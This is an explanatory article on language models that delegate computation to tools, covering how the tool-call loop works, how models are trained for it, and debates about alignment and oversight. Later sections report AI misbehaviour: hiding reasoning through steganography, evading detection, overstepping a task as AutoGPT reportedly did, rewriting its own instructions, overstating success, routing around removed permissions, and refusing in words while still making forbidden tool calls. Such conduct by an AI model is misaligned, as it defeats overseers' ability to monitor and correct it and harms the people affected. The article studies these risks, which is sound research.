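# Alignment and Verifiability of Language Models That Delegate Computation to External Tools

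## How a language model delegates computation

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Language models write fluently about arithmetic, logic and current events, but they can miscalculate, and their training data stops at a fixed date. Developers therefore connect them to *tools*, which are outside programs that a model can send requests to, such as calculators and search engines. The model, its tools and the software that connects them form a *hybrid system*.

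Language models first began delegating computation because they made errors without tools. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes models without tools that could explain a rule and then break it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, yet it worked through the same comparison correctly when asked to explain how to compare decimals. Zhang attributes the fault to the networks' architecture and expects it to persist at any scale, but such examples are not enough to establish this. Using a calculator for the arithmetic helps whether or not Zhang is right, though it also allows new errors in the exchange between the model and the calculator.

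### The loop

Suppose a user asks what a borrower will owe after five years on a loan of 10,000 at 6% a year, compounded monthly, with no repayments. The answer is 10,000 × (1 + 0.06/12)^60, or 13,488.50. A hybrid system reaches it in five steps, which OpenAI's *Function calling* and similar developer guides lay out in much the same way:

1. The *harness*, the ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls and passes the results back, sends the model the question and a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts.
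2. The model writes a *tool call*, a structured request with arguments. Here it might name a Python interpreter and supply the code `10000 * (1 + 0.06/12) ** 60`.
3. The harness runs the code.
4. The harness sends the conversation back to the model with the *tool result*, 13488.5015, added at the end.
5. The model continues from there. It either answers the user or writes another tool call, and the loop returns to step 3.

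Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the model only emits requests and other software executes them. The model receives the tool's description and result but not its code, so it cannot verify by inspection that the tool works as described.

By default the model determines whether to call a tool, though a developer can force a particular call or forbid calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which builds prompts, tracks the state of the task and keeps the loop going. On long tasks the harness may also drop old tool results or replace them with summaries, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

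When a call fails, the harness returns the error message as the tool result, and the model can correct its request and try again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will try two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user.

### Kinds of tool

A calculator evaluates an arithmetic expression, and a code interpreter runs a program, usually in Python. Both return exactly what the input specifies, apart from rounding.

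The two main types of logic solver are SAT solvers and SMT solvers. A SAT solver determines whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true, and an SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, arrays and other kinds of data. If a correctly built solver answers yes or no, the answer is exact, but on a hard problem it may run out of time or return "unknown". Some solvers also supply a certificate, extra output that lets a simple checker confirm the result. A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. Solvers and proof assistants are both *symbolic engines*, programs that manipulate formulas or logical statements by fixed, explicit rules.

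Search engines rank documents by estimated relevance, using word statistics or learned measures of similarity, so a highly ranked page can still be false or out of date. The same query may also return different pages a month later. A language model can also use another language model as a tool. This *sub-agent* does part of the task and reports back, and its report can be wrong in all the ways the first model's own text can.

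An exact tool gives the correct result for the input it receives, even if that input misrepresents the problem. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that an interpreter runs a wrong program exactly as written, so it doesn't catch mistakes made in turning the problem into code. Translating a question from ordinary language into code or logic that a tool can process is called *formalisation*.

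### Early systems

Formalisation was a visible weakness from the start. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a design from the company AI21 Labs in which a router, itself a specialised neural network, sends each question to a suitable module, such as a language model, a calculator or a database. Karpas and colleagues trained a model to extract sums from text and pass them to a calculator. After training on single-digit numbers only, the system added nine-digit numbers without error, while GPT-3 without a calculator got 25.5% of four-digit additions and 9.3% of five-digit additions right. But a version trained on sums written in digits scored 15.6% on the same kind of sum written in words ("twenty seven plus thirteen"). Because the calculator did all the arithmetic, every error came from the model passing it a wrong operation or a wrong number.

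Later that year, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) built the loop with prompting alone. It gave a large model one to six worked examples that alternated between a written thought, an action and an observation, and the model continued the pattern. For factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page or finish with an answer. This method was more accurate than reasoning without tools at checking claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly less accurate on questions that draw on several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). In a hand-checked sample of wrong answers to those multi-article questions, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures without search and none with it. With search, 23% of failures came from searches that found nothing useful and 47% from faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same steps.

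In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write a Python program instead of a worked solution, then ran the program in an interpreter to get the answer. This raised the score of Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, from 65.6% to 72.0% on grade-school word problems. When they replaced a number in each problem with a number of up to seven digits, Codex's score fell to 23.1% with reasoning in words, but only to 61.2% with programs. Python handles large numbers as easily as small ones, so most of the remaining errors were presumably in the programs the model wrote.

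Both of those methods relied on examples in the prompt. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained the habit into the model. Their model inserted candidate tool calls into ordinary text, a program ran the calls, and a filter kept only those that helped. The test of helping was whether the model predicted the following words better:

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following words given both the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with the call alone, and τ is a threshold. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the calls that passed the filter. The filter checks whether a result helps the model predict the text, not whether the result is true. This matters because one of the five tools was a question-answering system built on another language model, whose answers could be false.

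The idea reached the public in March 2023, when OpenAI's ChatGPT gained a plugin for Wolfram Research's computation services. Wolfram (2023) explained in *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* that ChatGPT wrote a query, received text back, and in effect used that text as a further prompt. In one conversation, the first result was about the wrong Mercury, and ChatGPT sent a new query. Users could open a box to see each exchange, and Wolfram advised them to always check both the query and the result. OpenAI has since discontinued plugins, but the advice still applies to later systems that delegate computation.

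### How current models learn to use tools

Training today usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) used 30,395 demonstrations, each containing a task, the available tools, the calls, the tool results and the final response. A stronger model often produces the demonstrations. *WEFT* (2026) used Kimi K3, which had up to four attempts at each turn. Both *WEFT* and *Cowork-Gym* (2026) leave tool results out of the training signal, so the model reads them as context but is not trained to predict them. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that had learned to predict tool results might write its own instead of waiting for the real ones.

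The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with working tools and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. The usual signal is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether a grader judges the final answer correct. In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the steps in higher-scoring attempts more likely and those in lower-scoring attempts less likely. *ASTRA* (2026) found that both stages improved tool use, with the larger gain coming from reinforcement learning.

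A language model can learn to delegate computation without demonstrations. *ToRL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and returned error messages to it when its code failed. *ReTool* (2025) trained its model on demonstrations first, then used reinforcement learning to reward results. During the second stage, the model began calling the interpreter earlier in its reasoning and fixing its own faulty code, and its responses became about 40% shorter. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) used the same two stages and needed only 2,000 mathematics samples for the first.

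An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so a model earns the same reward whether it reached the right answer by sound steps or by luck. *WEFT* partly addresses this by withholding positive credit from turns with malformed calls or pointless repetition, even when the attempt succeeded. Sound work can also go unrewarded. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that tool failures and inconsistent environments make rewards unreliable, so a model can do everything properly and earn no reward because a server was down.

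Training also makes a model better at using some tools than others. Anthropic reports that Claude was trained on thousands of successful runs that used the exact formats of certain standard tools, including a command line and a text editor, and that it calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

### Alignment and verifiability

A hybrid system is *aligned* to the extent that it pursues what its users and developers intend. It is *verifiable* to the extent that people or other programs can check whether its answer is right and how it reached it.

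A system can be aligned without being verifiable. An assistant that gives the loan balance as 13,488.50 without calling a tool has done what the user wanted. The user can recalculate the balance, but no record shows where the assistant's figure came from. If the user had instead asked for the cheapest loan on offer that day, and no search results were saved, even the answer might be impossible to check a month later.

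In the more worrying reverse case, the assistant runs the correct formula, reports the correct balance, and then submits a loan application that the user never requested. The log contains every call, so anyone can confirm the balance and see how the assistant got it, but the assistant has still acted against its user's wishes.

A system's work may be only partly verifiable. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs. Lean confirms that each finished proof is correct, but AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposed a particular intermediate step.

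### Four links in one calculation

Between the user's question and the final reply, the loan calculation passes through four links, and each can fail while the other three hold.

| Link | Example of a failure | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Formalisation | The model writes the formula for yearly compounding, 10,000 × 1.06^5 | A balance of 13,382.26 |
| Execution | The tool rounds the monthly rate from 0.005 to 0.01 and computes the rest correctly | A balance of 18,166.97 |
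| Reading the result | The model mistakes the balance for the interest | Interest of 13,488.50, when the true interest is 3,488.50 |
| Report | The model states that it ran the code, but it made no tool call | Any figure, possibly the right one |

The execution failure is more realistic than it looks, because the calculator that Schick and colleagues gave their model rounded every result to two decimal places. It is also the easiest of the four to notice, because the balance is far too high. The code that uses the yearly formula runs without an error and produces a figure only 106.24 below the correct one. In the last row, the figure may be correct, and only the harness's record of calls can show that the statement is false.

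If each link holds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all four hold in 0.95^4 of cases, or about 81%. But the failures are probably not independent. The same model writes the formula, reads the result and reports on it, so one misunderstanding can break several links, and a confusing question makes every link more likely to fail. Chiatti and colleagues note that in long sequences, an early error in choosing a tool or reading its result can cascade into later steps. Retries can counter this, because a later step sometimes repairs an earlier one.

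If we don't assume that the links fail independently, the chance that all four hold ranges from 80%, if no two ever fail on the same question, to 95%, if they always fail together. Clustered failures therefore make the whole system look more reliable than the simple product suggests. They also make each failure harder to catch from inside the loop, because a model that has wrongly assumed the loan compounds yearly will not flag a result of 13,382.26 as odd.

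## Arguments that delegation makes alignment easier or harder

Much of the debate about delegation and alignment dates from 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT began running language models in long loops. In AutoGPT, which is open source, a model splits a user's goal into smaller goals, pursues each one with tools such as web search, and checks its own progress. Some researchers welcomed such systems because they do much of their work through text and ordinary software, which people can read and restrict. Others worried that programs like AutoGPT turn a text predictor into something that acts in the world.

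The two camps mostly agree about how these systems work, but they disagree about how much of the important reasoning will remain visible to people and whether a system made of safe parts is itself safe.

### Reasoning that people can read

Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2023 that a language model inside a harness would be easier to align than most other routes to advanced AI. A user gives the system its goals in ordinary language, the harness can repeat those goals in every prompt, and the system writes its plans and intermediate conclusions in English. Herd also argued that companies would build such systems anyway, so nobody would have to pay extra for a safer design.

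Stephen Fowler's *Scaffolded LLMs: Less Obvious Concerns* (2023) is pessimistic overall but accepts part of the argument that delegation makes alignment easier. Fowler repeats a well-known example in which developers rewarded a program for passing flags in a boat race, and it learned to circle the flags instead of completing the course. A user can, by contrast, simply tell a language model to win the race.

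Herd was only somewhat optimistic, putting the chance of failure at roughly 50%. The transcripts would be far too long for anyone to read in full, nobody knew how much processing the model did between one word and the next, and nothing in the design kept the system's goals stable as it learned.

Fabien Roger gave the argument a more exact form in three "translucent thoughts" hypotheses:

1. The first AIs able to automate all cognitive tasks will have language models at their core.
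2. A language model cannot find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass, which is one run of the network and produces one token (a word or part of a word).
3. Language models will solve complex tasks by writing English text.

Roger gave the hypotheses a probability of around 20%, on the condition that such AI arrives before 2030.

The claim about single passes depends on the number of sequential steps a network can perform, which is roughly its number of layers. Roger expected networks to have fewer than 2,000 layers before 2030 and judged that a plan to defeat humanity would need more steps than that. A person needs minutes to work out a complicated deception, and a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so the brain has time for more than 100,000 steps. A model can take more steps by writing, because each new token starts another pass that can read what the earlier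 passes wrote. Even if only one token in ten carries useful information, 4,000 tokens multiply the available steps by 400. A model would therefore have to use the text to work out any long plan, and an overseer could find the plan there.

Roger did not think such systems would be safe by default. Training that rewards only accurate answers might teach a model to hide information in ordinary-looking wording, a practice called steganography. Overseers would also need software that could summarise thousands of exchanges and miss almost nothing. The hypotheses could also be wrong, because a model with extraordinary hacking skill might not need a long plan, and enough reinforcement learning might produce a private language more efficient than English. The doubt about private languages has grown since 2023, because reinforcement learning now makes up much more of training and researchers are developing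 models that reason in internal vectors instead of words.

Tools complicate Roger's count. A three-line program can run billions of sequential steps, and only the program and its output enter the record, so a long computation no longer has to pass through text. But the program states those steps exactly, and the harness ran exactly that program. A model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before or between its answers and tool calls, has no similar tie to what drove its decision. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which calls the boundary between model and harness the "Cartesian cut", points out that calls and explanations travel through the same channel. The channel can therefore look more legible than it is. Herd's argument is strongest for the calls and weaker for the prose around them.

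Fowler adds that text can mislead a reader even when nothing is hidden, because a model may not process a phrase the way people understand it. For example, some models in the GPT-3 family reacted bizarrely to meaningless strings known as glitch tokens. Fowler worried that a harmless-looking prompt, perhaps one full of references to Renaissance Italy, might trigger scheming. But later models did not have those particular faults, and Fowler spent a few hours looking for such a prompt in a simple system without finding one.

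### Tools without goals, models in narrow roles

A SAT solver has no goals and does not behave differently when someone is testing it. If a language model delegates part of a computation to a solver, developers don't need to worry about hidden aims in that part.

*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* (2025) likewise treats a tool as fundamentally safer than an agent, because a tool extends the intentions of whoever operates it, but notes the objection that this only shifts responsibility to the operator. In a hybrid system, the language model is the immediate operator. A calculator works out repayments as accurately for a fraudulent loan as for an honest one, so a harmless tool does not show that the model using it is aligned.

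Eric Drexler proposed restricting the operator as well. He argued in 2023 that language models learn to predict text and have no inherent goals, but readily play characters with goals of their own, including dangerous ones. Making a model behave well in every situation looks very difficult, but getting acceptable behavior in one role is much easier if the role has set inputs, a short list of permitted actions and a task that ends, and if the model carries no memory from one task to the next.

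In Drexler's design, models propose plans, criticise them and carry them out, while people use the criticism to choose between plans. For the loan in the earlier example, one copy of a model might write the formula and another might check it without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The harness would not let either copy submit an application, and the borrower would decide. Extra roles are easy to add, because similar roles need only different prompts. No single step has high stakes, and people can revise the plan as results come in. Drexler therefore thinks the arrangement can tolerate models that usually do roughly what people want and occasionally make serious mistakes.

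Leaving decisions to people is a safeguard only if they actually consider what they are approving. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that a system with no power to act can still steer people through its advice, and that people who approve recommendations all day may stop examining them. Limiting systems to narrow roles also would not remove the commercial reasons to build systems that act on their own. Drexler accepts that some developers will neglect safety whatever methods are available.

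*LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment* (2026) describes how a system meant never to help anyone produce weapons could still give a user dangerous instructions in harmless-looking pieces over many sessions, even if every component worked as designed. Recognising that the pieces are dangerous in combination takes a language model, but the model does not see the earlier sessions. Those are recorded in a memory system, which cannot interpret them. The paper proposes training models to look for such records and building memory systems that expose them.

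That remedy conflicts with part of Drexler's. A model that starts each task with no memory is more predictable, but it would also miss a pattern spread over ten conversations. Drexler allows stored records if people can audit them, and concedes that this could be difficult. Short, separate tasks seem best suited to addressing risks that are contained within a single task.

### Proving parts of the system safe

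Developers can prove things about ordinary software that nobody can yet prove about a large neural network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, built a research programme on this difference. Their design has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
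- A *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

Dalrymple credits Drexler with an earlier version of the idea, which separated specification, problem-solving and the checking of solutions.

Delegation makes alignment easier in two ways. The verifier can check a proposed output without understanding the network that produced it. Developers can also replace parts of a network with conventional programs and verify those programs. A proof that a calculator is correct applies to every later model that uses it, whereas developers have to repeat behavioural tests for each new model.

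Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. World models range from level 0, which means having none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, which is a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, and ordinary testing ranks well below that.

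Some rules can be verified with almost no world model. For example, "Never submit a loan application without the user's recorded approval" concerns only the calls that the harness passes on. Verifying "Never recommend a loan that will harm the borrower" requires a definition of harm and a model of the borrower's future income. Progress in automated proof makes verification easier, but it does not supply a definition of harm.

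A guarantee also holds only as far as the world model is accurate. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical flaws in hardware that the proofs assumed would work properly.

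Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort identifying threats directly. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and doubts that it will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

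Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this criticism. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, but they at least write theirs down. They also argue that if AI becomes able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last reply is the weakest, because an AI system might predict people well using a network that nobody can audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them, which would work for some rules but make others impossible to satisfy.

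The objection is much stronger for some parts of a hybrid system than for others. A proof that a solver's answers are correct, or that a harness blocks unapproved applications, depends on few facts about the world. Proving that a financial adviser never does harm requires so many that the entire difficulty may lie in writing them down.

### How much tools add to a model's abilities

Delegation also makes systems more capable, and a more capable system can do more damage if its aims are wrong. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) set out to prove that tools let a model use strategies that a text-only model cannot. They study mathematics, but their proof does not depend on whether a strategy is useful or harmful. For example, a model that can write a short loop to check a million numbers can also write one to try a million passwords.

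Let x be a problem and y a *trajectory*, the full sequence of tokens in an attempt to solve x, including tool calls and their results. Let p(y|x) be the probability that a system produces y given x.

- The *support* of the system is every trajectory it could possibly produce: supp(p) = {y : p(y|x) > 0}.
- Its *empirical support* is every trajectory it produces with at least some chosen probability ε: supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ ε}.
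- Its *feasible support* under a token budget B is a set of strategies, where two trajectories count as the same strategy if they use the same core algorithm. A strategy belongs to the set if at least one of its trajectories has a probability above zero and costs no more than B tokens, counting the prompt, the model's text and everything sent to or from the tool.

Lin and Xu start from a theorem by Fang Wu and colleagues that reinforcement learning without tools changes the probabilities of trajectories the original model could already produce, but cannot add new ones to the model's support. Training cannot reward a correct solution that the model would never produce.

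#### The proof

The first theorem states that for some ε and some family of problems, the empirical support of a text-only model lies strictly inside that of the same model with a tool. The proof has two halves. A model with a tool can write anything the text-only model can, simply by never calling the tool. It can also do something more. Suppose the solution contains H(x), a string of m bits from a *random oracle*, an imaginary black box that gives each new input a random output and repeats that output if asked again. The model with the tool looks the string up, while the text-only model has to guess it:

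q_text(y\*|x) = p_TIR(y\*|x) × 2^(−m)

Here y\* is the correct trajectory, and q_text and p_TIR are the distributions of the text-only model and the model with the tool. If m is 20 and the model with the tool produces y\* a tenth of the time, the text-only model produces it about once in ten million attempts. Any ε between those two probabilities separates the models.

A random oracle is more like a search engine or a private database than a Python interpreter. A text-only model could in principle work out the results of Python code by applying Python's rules step by step in writing, so the second theorem is about the length of that writing.

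Suppose a lender adds interest to the loan every day for 30 years and rounds each day's interest to the nearest cent. The rounding means that the usual formula no longer gives the exact balance. In cents, the calculation is:

```
balance = 1000000
for day in range(10950):
    balance += round(balance * 0.06 / 365)
```

If a model wrote out each day's sum in 20 tokens, the same calculation would take 219,000 tokens. Lin and Xu limited responses in their experiments to 16,384 tokens. Extending the loan to 300 years would lengthen the written version to about 2.2 million tokens but change only one number in the code.

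The second theorem generalises this by showing that, for any budget, there is a problem size at which the written version no longer fits but the program still does. The model with the tool can also use every strategy that works in text, so its feasible support is strictly larger than the text-only model's.

#### Which assumptions carry the theorems

The two halves of the first proof use different definitions of support. Lin and Xu show that the text-only model's plain support lies inside that of the model with the tool, but the theorem is about empirical support. A model that calls a tool half the time has less probability left for purely written solutions, so a solution with a probability of 0.02 could drop to 0.01 and fall below an empirical-support threshold of 0.015. Restating the theorem in terms of plain support would not fix it, because a lucky guess has a tiny but nonzero probability.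 The simplest repair is to count only correct solutions. Each contains H(x), so for large m the text-only model almost certainly has none above the threshold, and its empirical support, being empty, lies inside that of the model with the tool.

In the second theorem as printed, a single problem size works for every budget. That cannot be right, because a large enough budget would fit any fixed calculation. In the proof, the size depends on the budget, and the theorem holds if read that way.

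It also assumes that the number of tokens in a program stays the same as the problem grows, which is true of the loan example but not of every problem. A system of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients, which use up the token budget unless the tool can read them from a file. The budget also leaves out running time, so a short program counts as feasible even if it would take a century to run.

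For alignment, the theorem's most important limitation is that it counts strategies rather than answers, so a text-only model can lose a strategy and still solve the problem. For example, it cannot feasibly add the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one by one, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 50,000,005,000,000 in a line. Feasible support also includes strategies that a model would use once in a trillion attempts, so enlarging it may make little difference to what the model does. The theorem still matters for long computations that have no shortcut, where a token limit stops a model working in text but may not stop one with an interpreter.

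#### The experiments

Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on 10,000 mathematics problems with access to Python. They compared it with the original Qwen3-8B working in text. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. When k is large, this includes problems the model can solve only occasionally, not just those it usually solves. They tested both models on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 512 of the hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection.

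| Test | Python, 1 attempt | Text, 1 attempt | Python, 256 attempts | Text, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH, hardest 512 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts are just two problems on one set and three on the other. The Omni-MATH result is more convincing. Problems that only the model with Python could solve made up 15.4% of the whole set, while those that only the text-only model could solve made up 1.8%.

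However, the model with Python had also been trained by reinforcement learning, and the text-only model had not. Lin and Xu did train a text-only model this way, but did not use it in the pass@k comparison. Earlier research found that such training often lowers a text-only model's score at high k, so training alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though this does not show how much of the gap came from Python.

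The model with Python also had an advantage on problems that don't suit a computer. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each Omni-MATH problem by how far standard algorithms could solve it. On the lowest-rated problems, the model with Python still led by about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts. In one geometry problem, it derived an equation and tested all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers up to 100 to see which had a solution. In another, it used short programs to test a guess before looking for a proof.

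More recent models score higher than these. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 both reached 99.2% on AIME 2025 with tools available. GPT-OSS-120B called a tool on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on only 66.4%, so the two models reached the same accuracy despite relying on tools to different degrees.

Lin and Xu also tried to make their model write code earlier in its reasoning, but adding a small bonus for early code to the reward caused training to collapse. The training method scores each attempt at a problem by subtracting the average reward across attempts and dividing by the standard deviation. If four attempts are all correct and earn bonuses of 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02, the shared reward for correctness cancels out and the bonuses become scores of about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training then penalizes two correct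 answers because their code came late.

One training method calculates the score for correctness first, then adds a limited adjustment for early code, too small to turn a positive score negative. With this method, the model made its first code call around token 1,000 instead of around token 4,000, and the average number of rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, with no measurable change in accuracy. Developers can therefore move more of a model's exploration into code that people can inspect, although people then have more code to inspect.

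Tools that make a system more capable do not by themselves make it misaligned, and they can also strengthen the checks on its work. Lin and Xu note that a proof checker or a set of software tests can rule out a wrong approach using very few tokens. Delegation becomes more dangerous when it increases what a system can do more than it increases what overseers can check.

### More actions, and goals that belong to no single part

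Many tools, unlike a calculator, can change things outside the conversation, so a model's mistakes can have direct effects. Fowler recounts a claim by Dan Neidle that AutoGPT, asked to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, then tried to report them to the UK tax authority. A text-only model that misunderstood its task in the same way could only have suggested reporting them. Developers also cannot assume that a model that behaves well in conversation will behave well when it acts, since experiments have found models making tool calls for requests they would refuse in text.

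The usual reply is that actions pass through the harness, where developers can log them, limit how often they occur or block them altogether. This can keep harm small even if the model's aims are wrong. But Fowler observes that the prompts, stored goals and memory of a hybrid system are often ordinary files, which are much easier to edit than the billions of numbers in a neural network. A system with access to those files could rewrite its own instructions. Developers can deny it that access, but a system that writes software must be able to change some files.

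Fowler also suggests that harmful traits could spread without anyone wanting them. Programmers copy and adapt the harnesses that seem to work best, so a system that slightly overstates its success has an advantage over an honest one. Fowler offers no example, and developers who measure performance independently would weaken the effect.

Unwanted goals could also come from how a system's parts are combined. *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* distinguishes an agent, which pursues goals, from a simulator, which imitates the people and situations in its training data. A language model that mainly simulates may have no strong goals. But if developers place it inside a process that keeps whatever earns the most, the whole system may act like an agent that uses the model's knowledge of people to reach a narrow target.

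The essay's example is a stock-trading system. A simulator playing a decent trader would mostly refuse to trade on inside information, though it might give in under enough pressure. A system optimised for profit is riskier. Developers could penalise only the insider trading they detect, so the penalty would also reward the system for avoiding detection. One reader objected that people have their own goals, so a faithful imitation of a person is not automatically aligned either. The authors agreed and acknowledged that their use of "alignment" had drifted.

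Training can also shift control from the harness to the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that developers used to put rules in the harness for when to stop, when to retry and which tool to choose, but reinforcement learning on tool use teaches the model its own versions. The harness may look the same while determining less of what the system does. The paper concludes that limits on actions remain useful but cannot replace alignment of the model itself. This seriously qualifies Herd's and Drexler's hopes for the software around the model.

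### Predictions that could settle the disagreement

Comparing a new model that uses tools with an old one that does not would settle little, because the new model differs in many other ways. A fair test keeps the model and the task the same and varies only the tools, the harness or the training. The two views then predict different results:

| Test | If delegation makes alignment easier | If delegation makes alignment harder |
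|---|---|---|
| Plant misbehaviour in tasks done with and without tools, and ask monitors to find it from the record | Monitors find more of it when the model uses tools | Monitors find no more of it, or less |
| Make the same harmful request as a question and as a task for tools | The model refuses equally often | The model carries out actions that it would refuse to describe |
| Test each component alone, then test the whole system | Failures of the whole trace back to components that failed their own tests | The whole fails even though every component passed |
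| Remove a permission that the model needs to finish its task | The model stops and reports the obstacle | The model looks for a way around it |
| Train the model further on tool use, rewarding only final results | Unwanted actions stay as rare as before | Unwanted actions become more common under the same harness |
| Review harmful incidents in real use | Most broke a rule that developers could have written as a formal specification | Most broke no rule that anyone knew how to formalise |

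Researchers need a different experiment to test Roger's hypotheses. They could stop a model from writing any intermediate text or code and measure the longest plan it can still produce. If that length stays short while the model's general abilities grow, the model still has to write down its important reasoning. If the length also grows, the intermediate text and code will reveal less of the model's reasoning each year.

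The measurement for the Cartesian cut is how much a system's behaviour changes when developers rewrite its prompts, tool descriptions or retry rules. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will gradually shift into the model, so each new generation should depend less on these details. Such systems would be more reliable but harder for developers to correct by changing the harness.

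## Whether refusals learned in text carry over to tool calls

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training them on written replies. A model with tools may write a refusal and still make the harmful tool call in the same turn. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) records Google's Gemma 3 27B doing this. A user asked it to "quietly pull a patient's full record" without an access request. The model replied that it could not, but it also called the patient-record tool to request protected health information. The harness that executes a model's tool calls normally runs such a call regardless of the accompanying text.

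Training a model to refuse in text could also affect its tool calls, because the same network writes both. But replies and calls begin with different tokens, so making "I can't help with that" more likely after a harmful question does not necessarily make a tool call less likely after a harmful task. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, propose a "dual pathway hypothesis", in which models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and safety training has mostly shaped the choice of words. They measured only behaviour, so they could not test this directly. The presence of tools may also make refusals less likely. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), a prompt that contains a task and tools creates a strong default towards calling, which other internal signals have to suppress.

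### The same request with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. The prompts come in matched sets of three: a plain chat question, an ordinary request with tools, and a request with tools that includes pressure or an attempt to persuade the model to ignore its safety training. Each field had five tools, such as one that sends wire transfers and one that changes grades. For each of the 20 tools, a fixed rule defined a forbidden action, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval.

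Their main measure is *conditioned divergence*, the share of a model's chat refusals that turn into unsafe calls once it has tools:

Δₘ = |{t ∈ T_R : unsafeₘ(t)}| / |T_R|

T_R is the set of harmful triples in which the model refused the chat version. unsafeₘ(t) holds if the model made a forbidden call in mode m, either the ordinary or the pressured request. The measure includes only triples in T_R, so a model does not score worse simply for refusing less often in chat.

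Conditioned divergence on ordinary requests ranged from 10% to 52% across five open models. The last column below can be calculated from the other rates that Gupta and colleagues report.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it did not refuse in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
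| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made fewer unsafe calls on the requests it had refused in chat. Some of its caution may have carried over to tool calls, or those requests may have been more obviously harmful. Command-R's figures are low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Pressure raised conditioned divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral but did not raise it for the other three models, so ordinary requests were enough to produce most of the gap.

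Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the prompts identical and varied only the tools. They simulated a bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. Across 1,500 runs, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B handled plain requests and requests that added ambiguity, arithmetic, claimed authority or an emergency. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, while Mistral did so in up to 18% of runs, depending on the type of request.

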